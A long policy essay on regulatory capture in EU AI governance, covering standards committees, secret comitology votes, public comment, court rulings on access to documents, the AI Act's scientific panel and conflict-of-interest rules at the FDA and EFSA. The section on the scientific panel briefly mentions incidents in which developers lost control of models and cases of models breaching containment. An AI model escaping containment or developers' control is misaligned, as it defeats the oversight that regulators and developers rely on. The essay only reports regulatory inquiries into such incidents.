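Developers don't know everything that matters. Rejected applicants know what happened when they tried to appeal, and hospital staff know which warnings they ignore at the end of a shift. JTC 21 needs this knowledge for its standards on human oversight, but the people who have it are the least likely to be able to spend a week at a meeting in Turin. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* warns that the standards may underrepresent citizens and small firms because large multinationals with teams of experts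 account for most of the participation.

### Is it capture?

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's three-part test to the main cases.

| Evidence | Is there a stated public interest? | Did policy shift toward industry? | Did industry act on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of JTC 21 and national committees | Yes, protecting health, safety and rights under the AI Act | Unknown, since the lists show only who attends | Yes, companies chose to send people |
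| Push to use ISO/IEC 42001 | Same | No on the main point, though work was delayed | Yes, according to one expert involved |
| Other texts based on ISO/IEC standards | Same | Possibly, but the working drafts are confidential | Partly, since company staff edited most of the texts with a named editor |
| Code of practice | Same | Discrimination left the fixed list, for a reason that may be legal | Companies objected, but what they said in the workshops is private |
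| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Yes, safety equivalent to existing rules | Not so far, since Tesla made concessions and the committee has not voted | Yes, the emails record lobbying |
| US framework for pre-release access | No published criteria | Unknown, though known interventions restricted companies | Unknown |

No case meets all three parts. The companies' intent is the easiest to establish, because they openly pay lobbyists. The shift is hard to establish because a researcher needs to know what the rule would have been without the lobbying. The code of practice comes closest because its drafts provide that baseline, but a lawyer could still defend the change on its merits.

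This does not clear JTC 21, because its secrecy would hide much of the evidence. The committee also fits Stigler's theory, since most of the people its standards will affect are unaware of it. Weak capture, in which companies soften rules that are still worth having, therefore seems a real possibility. The risk is greatest in the standards on bias and data quality, where vague wording would save companies the most. Strong capture seems less likely because the Commission rejected the text that large companies had pushed for, SBS leads a central working group, and the AI Act would still bind companies if the standards were bad.

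Once the Commission cites the standards, outsiders will be able to check how their wording differs from the ISO/IEC texts that preceded them. In European and international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and only requirements help a company gain the presumption of conformity. A consumer group could compare the clauses on bias and see where "should" had become "shall", or the reverse. It would still need the comments and minutes to learn who had asked for the softer wording.

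## Would public comment or published votes make the decisions more accountable?

People affected by an AI standard normally read its final wording only after drafting ends, and they may never learn who asked for a softer clause. Reformers usually propose public comment, which lets outsiders object to a draft while officials can still change it, and published votes, which let citizens see how their own government voted. The EU already has a weak form of public comment, and its institutions have argued about publishing votes since 2017.

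### Four weeks to comment

On 1 July 2016, the European Commission began posting draft delegated and implementing acts online for four weeks of comment (European Sources Online, *Better regulation*, 2016). Its handbook for officials, *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), calls this "feedback" and distinguishes it from consultation, in which officials ask specific questions and seek evidence, normally for 12 weeks. Feedback consists of general views on a text that officials have already written. EPHA (2025), a Brussels alliance of public-health groups, tells campaigners that the empty text box for feedback gives them more freedom than a questionnaire, but that civil society uses this route less often than others.

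According to EPHA, the Commission must also report, through its register of committee proceedings, how it took the feedback into account. It does not have to answer each commenter, so a hospital that finds a flaw in a draft may never learn why officials left it in.

The Commission can skip the feedback period on eight grounds. It does not have to give reasons, and nobody reviews its choice. One ground covers decisions that authorise an individual product, because the Commission presumes that the public could comment during the risk assessment. This is broadly true for pesticides, since the food-safety agency EFSA invites comments on the assessment, but vehicle approvals have no such stage. RDW assessed Tesla's system without consulting the public, and the Commission would probably treat an EU-wide approval as an individual authorisation. If so, people outside government and Tesla will have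 had no formal chance to comment at any point, even though approval would oblige the Commission to propose new general rules.

Draft standards stay open for comment longer, about 12 weeks for the AI quality-management standard, but comments go through a national standards body that may not forward them. The usual form has fields for the clause number and replacement wording, which a company's standards engineer can fill in easily. A nurse who knows that her ward ignores most of an AI system's alarms may not know which clause to amend.

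American federal agencies follow a stricter procedure called notice and comment, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons. Courts have also required agencies to answer every significant comment, and to start a new round of comments if the final rule departs too far from the proposal. An agency therefore cannot collect comments on one text and then adopt a substantially different one, whereas the chair of an EU committee can put such a text to the vote.

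| | Draft EU implementing act | Draft European standard | Proposed US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives comments | The Commission | A national standards body | The agency |
| Usual time | 4 weeks | About 12 weeks | 30 to 60 days |
| What commenters get back | A general account of how the Commission used the feedback | Nothing directly, since the working group answers the national bodies | A published answer to each significant point |
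| If drafters ignore a good objection | No clear ground for a lawsuit | National bodies can vote against the draft | A court can strike down the rule |

The threat of a lawsuit makes American agencies careful but slow. Large rules often take years, and agencies sometimes issue guidance instead because it needs no comment period. The European Commission adopts well over a thousand implementing acts a year and could not put them all through such a process, but it could do so for the few that set a number for something like "acceptable" risk.

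### Who comments, and do the rules move?

In a 2006 article, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether American agencies favour business when they revise their proposals. They collected more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, mostly on labour and transport matters that few newspapers covered. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule was stricter or looser than the proposal. Businesses sent about 57% of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. Final rules tended to move the way business commenters wanted, and the effect grew with business's share of the comments, while comments from everyone else had no measurable influence.

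This is evidence of influence but not of capture, because Yackee and Yackee measured the direction of change, not whether the public lost by it. In an earlier study of 11 rules, from 1998, Marissa Golden found that businesses dominated the comments but saw no clear sign that agencies gave in to them.

The comment period may come too late to matter much. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) studied 90 American standards for toxic air pollution, using the public file that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps on each rule. Before the agency published its proposals, it had well over a hundred times as many recorded contacts with industry as with public interest groups. Industry then sent about four-fifths of the comments, while public interest groups did not comment at all on roughly half of the rules. Many of these standards were highly technical and concerned a single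 type of factory, so companies had more to say. Still, officials who have spent two years solving a problem with one side's engineers are unlikely to start again because of a comment letter.

This study would be hard to repeat on the EU's AI measures. Wagner and her colleagues could count the early contacts only because the agency filed records of them. Since January 2025 the Commission's managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but that duty does not cover the national officials who vote or the experts on a standards committee.

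Commenters in Brussels are more evenly balanced than in the American studies, at least on subjects that campaigners care about. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports 288 submissions to a call for views on the Commission's own rules for consultation and law-making. Companies and business associations sent 122 of them, or 42%. General non-profits sent 65, individuals 31, trade unions 12, environmental groups 5 and consumer organisations 4. A call for views on testing procedures for high-risk AI would probably attract fewer campaigners and more firms.

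The changes that followed may weaken participation at the earlier stage, when people can still affect a law's main choices. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, the Commission's new urgency procedure effectively suspends the 12-week minimum for consultation on legislative proposals. The campaign group The Good Lobby joined more than 60 other organisations, unions and academics in a protest letter in June. *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026), published by the group, reports that a Commission director has since replied point by point. The new procedure does not change the four weeks for draft implementing acts, but people who had no time to comment on a law are more likely to discover its effect on them when the detailed measures arrive.

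Comments work best for finding mistakes. If a draft specification told makers of hiring software to compare selection rates by sex, a small company could point out that many of its clients don't receive data on applicants' sex. One well-informed comment is enough to reveal such a problem, whoever sends it. Comments are much worse for deciding how many qualified applicants a tool should be allowed to reject, because the people who write in are not a representative sample of the people affected. Commenters can still tell officials who would be harmed by the errors and what that harm is like, which the officials may not know.

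### When machines write the comments

Officials who count comments to gauge public opinion can be misled by fakes. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Companies working for a campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million against repeal, using invented names.

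Those comments were crude, and investigators could find many of them by their repeated phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that language models would remove this clue. He used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for poor people, and submitted them through the official website, where they made up more than half of all comments received. Volunteers did no better than chance at telling his comments from those people had written. He then told the officials, who removed his comments. Today's models write far better than his, and can vary the argument and the commenter's life story as well as the wording.

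Fake comments do less damage where officials weigh arguments instead of counting comments. Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 mass letter-writing campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016, and found that the agency responded to them less than to detailed technical comments, so fake letters would mostly have wasted its time. But this also means that real campaigns by large numbers of ordinary people achieve little, and machine-written comments give officials a new excuse to ignore them.

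Public comments can have little effect even when there are many of them. In early 2025, the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments, many from individuals, including artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work. The plan, published that July, did not deal with copyright. The White House had not promised to answer the comments, because it had requested information rather than proposed a rule.

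Language models could also help people whom comment procedures now exclude. A union with no standards engineer can ask a model to find the clause that covers alarms and turn a nurse's account into the replacement wording that the standards form requires. Officials can use models to group thousands of comments and find the one that reports a new problem. Both uses make the content of comments matter more and their number matter less. Officials would then need to know who is behind a comment mainly to judge a factual claim, such as a company's estimate of what a test would cost.

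### The plan to publish governments' votes

On 14 February 2017 the European Commission proposed publishing how each government votes in the appeal committee. The proposal came from frustration with decisions on modified crops and weedkillers. *Reform of the Comitology Regulation* (Mańko, 2021), a briefing for the European Parliament, counts 86 appeals between 2011 and 2018. In 79 of them the appeal committee gave no opinion, and the Commission usually went ahead alone. The French MEP Pascal Durand described the Commission as trapped "between the hammer of the Council and the anvil of the big companies", which could sue if it failed to decide.

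The plan would also count only governments voting for or against a draft towards the majority. In the invented vote on bias tests for hiring software, 22 supporting governments fell short of a qualified majority because Germany abstained. If governments voted the same way on appeal under the 2017 plan, Germany would not be counted, and the draft would pass because its supporters would have about 66% of the population of the countries that voted. Abstaining would no longer help to block a measure, and abstentions would be public.

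The rest of the plan was less useful. It let the chair call a further meeting at ministerial level, and let the Commission ask the Council for a non-binding opinion. The Commission had not consulted the public or assessed the plan's likely effects before proposing it.

Publication would also have covered fewer than one file in a hundred. The Commission planned to publish individual governments' votes only in the appeal committee. In 2018 that committee discussed 12 drafts, while the ordinary committees delivered 1,633 opinions. The coming TCMV vote on Tesla's system would have stayed secret under this plan unless the file went to appeal. The campaign group Transport & Environment demanded in *Shining a light on decision-making* that the reform apply to every committee.

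In December 2020 Parliament voted to go further. It wanted governments to give reasons for their vote, abstention or absence, with detailed reasons on health, safety, consumer protection and the environment. It also wanted the Commission to publish all committee documents and the names of the officials who attended. These changes passed by 633 votes to 36. A more radical change, which would have stopped the Commission from authorising a product when the appeal committee gave no opinion, passed by 450 to 224.

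The Czech Chamber of Deputies objected to the proposal to make decisions more transparent, arguing that publishing votes would politicise the committees. Fourteen farming and biotechnology organisations complained that it would make product approvals more complex and less predictable. The Council's lawyers held that sending files to ministers and to the Council went beyond what the treaties allow. The Council released only 3 of the 18 pages of their opinion.

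The proposal stalled in the Council. The European Commission decided on 16 July 2025 to drop it, and its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made this official in October. The same list withdrew two older proposals to revise the EU's law on public access to documents. The legislators therefore left the question of votes to the courts, where several cases were already under way.

### Bees, laxatives and the right to know

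In 2013, EFSA wrote guidance for national authorities on how to assess the risk that pesticides pose to bees. A committee of national officials discussed it for years without agreeing, and in 2019 the Commission sent it back to EFSA for revision. In 2020, Pollinis, a French organisation that works to protect bees, asked the Commission for documents about the guidance to find out what each government had said. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, the documents showed which countries had blocked the guidance.

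The Commission released some papers and withheld others. EU law lets an institution refuse access to documents about a matter it has not yet decided, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission argued that its decision on the bee guidance was still open because it intended to adopt some guidance one day. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2022, and the Commission appealed.

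The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 16 January 2025. According to its digest of the judgment, a decision-making process needs a defined object. By 2020 the 2013 text was no longer up for adoption, and nobody could know what a revised one would contain. Any harm to a future decision was therefore hypothetical, while the law requires a reasonably foreseeable risk. If a general intention to return to a subject were enough, the Commission could withhold anything on that subject.

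The Pollinis judgment helps citizens find out why a proposal was abandoned, but it does not give them access to files on proposals still being decided. In the Tesla case, the Commission must authorise or refuse one specific system, yet it could still argue that revealing national positions now would disrupt the vote. The judgment would help more if the Commission shelved a specification on bias because governments disagreed, and a consumer group then asked which governments had objected.

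A year later, the same court considered whether the Commission may routinely keep votes secret. Bart Van Vooren, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, had followed a 2020 measure restricting certain plant substances that act as laxatives. The voting sheet showed 22 governments in favour and 5 against. When he and his firm asked for the emails in which governments had voted, the Commission refused access to 21 votes in favour, one fewer than on the sheet. He suspected that it had counted an abstention as a yes, which mattered because the opponents were very close to blocking the measure. But silence counts as agreement in a written vote, so one missing reply could also explain the difference.

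On 5 February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. *EU Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality for Member State Votes* (Van Vooren and Sturla, 2026), written from the winning side, reports that the Court refused to treat votes as confidential by default. To withhold votes, the Commission must show with specific evidence that releasing them would seriously undermine the decision concerned, and a general appeal to trust among governments is not enough. The Court also linked openness to an administration that is "more accountable to the citizen in a democratic system", and applied this to implementing acts of general scope. But it declined to hold that votes must always be public.

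A third case went the same way on 25 March, when the General Court ruled that the Commission should have given ClientEarth, an environmental law group, access to documents on a pesticide harmful to bees and fish (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026, *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*). The group had asked for governments' positions and votes. ClientEarth's *Secrecy in EU pesticide approvals ruled unlawful* (2026) calls the judgment a major step towards accountability, though the group had made its request in 2021.

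Delay is the main weakness of relying on the courts. Each of the three applicants waited about five years for its ruling, while an EU-wide approval of a vehicle system can last as little as 36 months. A Swede who asked this winter how her government voted on Tesla could win her case after the approval had expired. Winning also doesn't guarantee release of the document, because the Commission must then decide on the request again. The rulings do give the Commission a reason to stop refusing such requests, because it now expects to lose when it has only general arguments.

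Publishing votes routinely would not require a new law. Under the 2011 regulation, each committee adopts its own rules of procedure by a simple majority, on a proposal from the chair and based on the Commission's standard rules. The Commission and 14 governments could therefore probably agree to publish votes on AI measures, even though the wider reform has failed.

### What committees do when others can watch

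The US Federal Reserve accidentally created a test of the Czech deputies' worry about politicisation. Its Federal Open Market Committee meets in private to set interest rates. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts of the meetings since the 1970s, which most members had not realised, and agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke when they expected privacy with how they spoke once they knew the Fed would publish the transcripts.

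Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) recorded when members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had proposed. Members did so less often after 1993, when the Fed, which already published their formal votes, began publishing their discussions too. Those who had been willing to argue in private and then vote with the chairman now tended to keep their disagreement to themselves.

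Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) studied the same change using software that sorts speech into topics. They expected publicity to affect newer members most, because those members still had reputations to make, so they compared changes in newer members' speech with changes in veterans' speech. The newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. When the committee turned to the decision itself, they joined in less and stayed closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. Newer members also became more influential, measured by how much other members later took up their topics, which suggests that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss in independence.

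Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018), members of small committees each held a piece of information, talked and then voted, and gained from looking competent to an observer. The observer saw only the group's decision, the decision and each person's vote, or the decision, votes and discussion. Transparency made the committees worse at pooling information, both in discussion and in voting. Members shared more than the theory predicted, but less than they would have in secret.

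Members of these committees wanted to look clever, but a national official mainly has to look loyal, and a bargaining model that Stasavage published in 2004 fits officials better. Suppose a transport official thinks that a 10% speed margin is a fair compromise, given the evidence. Voters at home cannot judge the evidence, and some suspect her of being too close to carmakers. She can accept the 10% if the talks are private. In public talks, voters cannot tell an honest official who accepts it from a captured one, so she holds out for zero to prove her independence. Other officials do the same for their own audiences, and the talks fail although most of them would have accepted the deal. The model also includes a drawback of secrecy, which is that an official who really is too close to carmakers can accept a bad deal without anyone knowing.

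When an EU committee reaches no opinion, the Commission can often decide alone, whereas in most settings failed talks leave things as they were. Governments that postured for their voters could therefore end up with less influence over the measure than if they had compromised quietly.

The Council of the European Union has long published how each government votes on laws (*Results of public votes*), and it still passes them. Ministers do most of their bargaining in private, then vote publicly. France and Germany announced their positions on Tesla while the case was still open and kept negotiating concessions. The evidence therefore supports keeping discussions private more than it supports keeping votes secret.

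### What to publish, and when

Of a committee's records, agendas and successive drafts would do the least harm if published. Officials can speak candidly even when the text of a proposed law is public, and they can black out test data. In the Tesla case, a published draft would have shown the 10% speed margin as a proposed legal condition instead of a figure in news reports about talks with a German ministry. Pedestrian groups could have asked why it was not 5% or zero before the committee voted. If the chair then changed the margin, a second published draft would show the change. For a specification on bias, people could see a clause change from "shall" to "should", from a requirement to a recommendation, and ask why. Publishing drafts exposes officials to more lobbying, but the companies with the most at stake usually already know what the drafts contain.

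The harm from publishing attendance lists and declared interests depends on who attends. For JTC 21, a list of experts' employers and clients would have done little harm, and it would have ended the dispute over whether business holds a majority. It would also have met much of what the Ombudsman wanted from her inquiry into the standards bodies. Parliament's demand for the names of national officials is harder to support, because Tesla's customers flooded Norwegian officials with emails, and a public list of names would make that easier in 27 countries. Naming the ministry or agency is enough to hold a government responsible. A log of officials' contacts with the applicant would be more useful than their names. With such a log, the public could have learned of Tesla's early approach to the Swedish authorities without a records request.

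Publishing final votes with reasons would have the largest effect on accountability. A Swedish voter could see whether the agency that votes for Sweden had accepted or rejected the road administration's objection to speeding, and why. A government that relied on American crash figures would have to say so, and researchers could point out the flaw. A coalition that abstained because its parties disagreed would at least have to state a reason publicly. Researchers studying capture would also get the country-by-country records they now lack.

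Some governments would give empty reasons for their votes, such as "we support the compromise", and reporters would have to press them for better ones. Publication would also make some votes more rigid, because ministers would anticipate the headlines when instructing their officials. Releasing the votes only when the Commission adopts or drops the measure would limit this, because governments could still change position during the talks without explaining each step. Ministers already face pressure from headlines on a file as famous as Tesla's, so publication would help most on obscure files, where no minister now has to explain anything.

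Full transcripts do the most to discourage frank discussion, and the Fed's experience shows that a five-year delay in releasing them does not remove this effect. A transcript of the TCMV's meetings might have captured the Nordic officials' doubts about ice and moose, or it might have led them to raise those doubts privately outside the meeting. They did raise them in emails, and they wrote frankly even though citizens of their countries can request official correspondence. People seem less inhibited by the possibility that someone will request an email than by the certainty that every word will be published under their name.

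After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank of England's interest-rate committee kept its early discussions off the record but agreed to publish, after eight years, a transcript of the meeting at which members explain and cast their votes. An EU committee could also separate private discussion from voting, but without publishing a transcript. Officials would argue in private, perhaps with minutes that list the arguments but not the speakers. Before the vote, each delegation would state its position and reasons for the record, and the Commission would publish these statements with the measure.

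## Can independent expert panels limit capture?

Officials often rely on figures that only the company can supply, and publishing each government's reasons for its vote would not show whether those figures were right. An independent panel gives officials a second opinion from people who understand the technology and have nothing to gain from the answer.

The value of a panel's opinion depends on the panel's rules. Whoever selects the members can shape the advice, so panels usually make candidates declare their jobs, shares and research funding, and publish the declarations so outsiders can object. If a panel also publishes its opinions, the public can see when a regulator ignores one. But the regulator still faces few consequences for ignoring an opinion unless it has to explain why. EU law on genetically modified food requires the Commission to explain any draft decision that departs from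 the opinion of EFSA, the food safety agency. Without such a duty, a panel may even help a captured regulator by letting it claim that it consulted experts.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The panel's main job is to help the AI Office enforce those rules. Most members work at universities, and the others at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

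The 2025 regulation that created the panel gives each EU country one to three members, if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, reports that national governments pressed for these quotas when the Commission needed their approval. He doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. The quotas did constrain the choice, as 49 members on the Commission's published list come from the EU and those three countries, one more than the minimum.

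Members of the European Commission's scientific panel on AI may not work for an AI provider during their term, or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission asks candidates about their jobs, consultancies, advisory board roles and research support over the past five years. It also asks about shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company, and about the interests of spouses, parents and children. Declaring an interest doesn't disqualify anyone, but Commission officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict, and can then reject the candidate or exclude them from particular discussions and votes. A researcher who left an AI company last year, or whose laboratory accepts its grants, may therefore serve. The Commission publishes the declarations, but asks search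 engines not to list them.

The panel includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for leading developers. Such people know far more than most academics about how these models behave, and they learned it through contact with the companies.

Before the appointments, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged the Commission to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts as the Act expects. It suggested putting conflicted experts on the advisory forum instead, which represents interests openly. In November the forum elected one co-chair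 for commercial views and one for non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Responding to this kind of argument, Zenner said that the best people often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that a panel can be impartial as a group if enough members have no such ties.

ICCL is right that the ties are common. Its letter cites a 2021 paper in which Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. But this finding also supports Zenner, because a ban on everyone with such funding would exclude much of the field.

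### What the panel can do

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model. It can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). An alert lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. Unlike many advisory bodies, the panel can act without being asked.

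An alert needs the votes of 31 members, a majority of the full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and closes the alert if it decides not to. Under the regulation, the AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", but the list of what it must publish does not mention alerts. The AI Office could therefore close an alert without the public learning that it existed, and confidentiality rules might stop members from revealing it.

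The panel also has limited access to evidence. It can obtain a company's internal documents only if 20 members support a request and the AI Office agrees. Only the member in charge of the task and two colleagues may then read them, so nearly all the members voting on an alert would have to rely on those three people's account of the documents. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid.

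The panel has had little time to use these powers. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result. Experts who design such tests are well placed to notice what a company's answer leaves out. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their first work, which covers subjects such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert.

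### What American drug committees did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted outside committees on medicines for decades, and their members vote in public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions and found that the agency followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

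The 36 departures mostly favoured the companies. By late 2022 the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, and all but 5 of the 147 that they had supported. Many of the 20 approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have justified them, so the FDA did not always overrule its advisers. But it seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence. The most disputed approval was of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021, after a nearly unanimous vote against it. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study.

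An 88% match is weak evidence that the committees influenced the agency. The FDA may have found its advisers convincing, or the advisers may have predicted what it was going to do anyway. The agency may also have picked members likely to agree with it. It adds temporary members for each meeting, and they made up half the voters from 2017 to 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's decisions in 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

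The results also depend on how long after a vote researchers keep counting FDA actions. BioWorld reports an earlier study in which the FDA departed from 48% of committee votes on safety measures and chose the less restrictive course in 12 of those 13 departures. Daval and colleagues found only 3 departures in 26 safety votes. The earlier study checked what the FDA had done within a year, while Daval and colleagues counted actions up to November 2022, which gave slow safety measures time to appear.

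The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. The fall may reflect the cost of meetings or the agency's confidence in its own staff, but it means companies face fewer outside experts. The AI panel has an advantage here because it can issue alerts without being invited.

### Which financial ties matter?

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), the largest study of conflicts on these committees, examined 15 years of votes by 1,379 members. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. If members without ties voted yes half the time, the first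 group would vote yes about 60% of the time and the second about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

A biased vote does not often change the result. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a paper's argument that conflicts have little practical effect on committees' decisions. The two findings are compatible because, on a committee of 15, replacing two untied members with two of the advisory-board members in the example would add less than one yes vote on average. That difference would matter in close votes, and the study of votes could not measure how much tied members persuaded the others.

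For the AI panel, this evidence supports a stricter rule on people who advise a single developer than on those who have worked with several, but only for decisions about one company's model. A consultant to three AI companies may have no reason to favour one of them, but all three would probably prefer a lenient method of evaluation, so her ties would no longer cancel out when the panel advises on rules for all companies. The size of that effect can't be estimated from votes on individual drugs.

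Money can also reach members through the organisations they belong to. The same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, studied the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had money from the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often did not disclose the link at the meeting. The study did not test whether the ties changed any votes. The AI panel's form is better on this point than the FDA's because it asks directly whether a candidate's research organisation has received support from a company with an interest in the panel's work.

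### Stricter rules at Europe's agencies

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tightened its conflict-of-interest rules after a series of scandals. In 2010 the French MEP José Bové revealed that the chair of its management board, Diána Bánáti, also sat on the board of ILSI Europe, an institute funded largely by food and chemical companies. She gave up the ILSI seat, but in May 2012 she left EFSA to become ILSI Europe's director. That month the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts. In October the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that none of the four EU agencies it had examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

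Critics could then use EFSA's published declarations to check its progress. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that later counted JTC 21's members, reported that 59% of the experts on EFSA's panels had ties to the industries EFSA regulated in 2013, and 46% in 2017. EFSA disputed the method, which counted more kinds of ties than the agency's own rules did.

In June 2017 EFSA adopted a two-year "cooling-off" period, which keeps people off a panel if they have recently worked for or advised a company on matters within that panel's remit. It also capped industry funding at 25% of an expert's research budget. The Observatory objected that an expert could still join a panel after recently advising the same company on another subject. The AI panel's rules are looser than EFSA's because they include no cooling-off period.

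Independent members also need independent evidence. After the glyphosate dispute, a 2019 EU law required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, except for confidential data. Companies must also register studies when they commission them, so that they cannot quietly drop unfavourable ones. AI developers have no equivalent duty to register safety tests with the AI panel.

The Court of Justice has set an even stricter standard for medicines. The Commission refused D & A Pharma's application to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, after negative opinions from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), one expert the agency's committee consulted had a conflict of interest serious enough to undermine the procedure. The Court annulled the refusal and held that the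 EMA must ensure its experts are impartial, and cannot make the applicant prove that one of them was biased.

Three days before the ruling, neurologists had advised the EMA on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reports that after the ruling the agency annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed its decision. According to a legal commentary on Lexis+, the difficulties are likely to be worst for rare diseases, where there are few qualified experts and most of them work with drug companies. Research on the most advanced AI models is a similarly small field.

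The Hopveus case also shows who can enforce the rules. D & A Pharma went to court because it had lost. An AI developer could likewise challenge a decision that followed a panel's alert if some members had ties to its rivals. But if members were too friendly to the developer and the panel never issued an alert, there might be no decision to challenge. Lawsuits therefore push agencies harder to exclude experts who might be hostile to a company than those who might favour it.

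### The American law on advisory committees

FDA drug committees meet in public because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Congress passed it in 1972, partly because it worried that industry groups were advising agencies behind closed doors. The Act applies to groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and submit statements, and make the committee's papers available. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests or the agency itself.

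Agencies may close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security, but this has not hollowed out the rule for medicines. Among 409 meetings, Daval and colleagues mention two whose topics they could not classify because the meetings were closed. The gaps in the Act's coverage matter more:

- A committee made up entirely of federal officials falls outside the Act. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that this remains true when lobbyists attend, as long as they have no vote or veto.
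- Subcommittees that report to a larger committee, rather than to the agency, can usually meet in private.
- The Department of Homeland Security can exempt its own advisory committees.
- The Act covers advice from a group, so an agency can hear companies privately one at a time.

The last gap probably covers much of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, under which officials deal with individual developers. The Act may not cover private standards bodies either. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on judicial candidates, although the department regularly relied on the committee. A similar law in Europe might therefore not open JTC 21's meetings unless it expressly named standards bodies.

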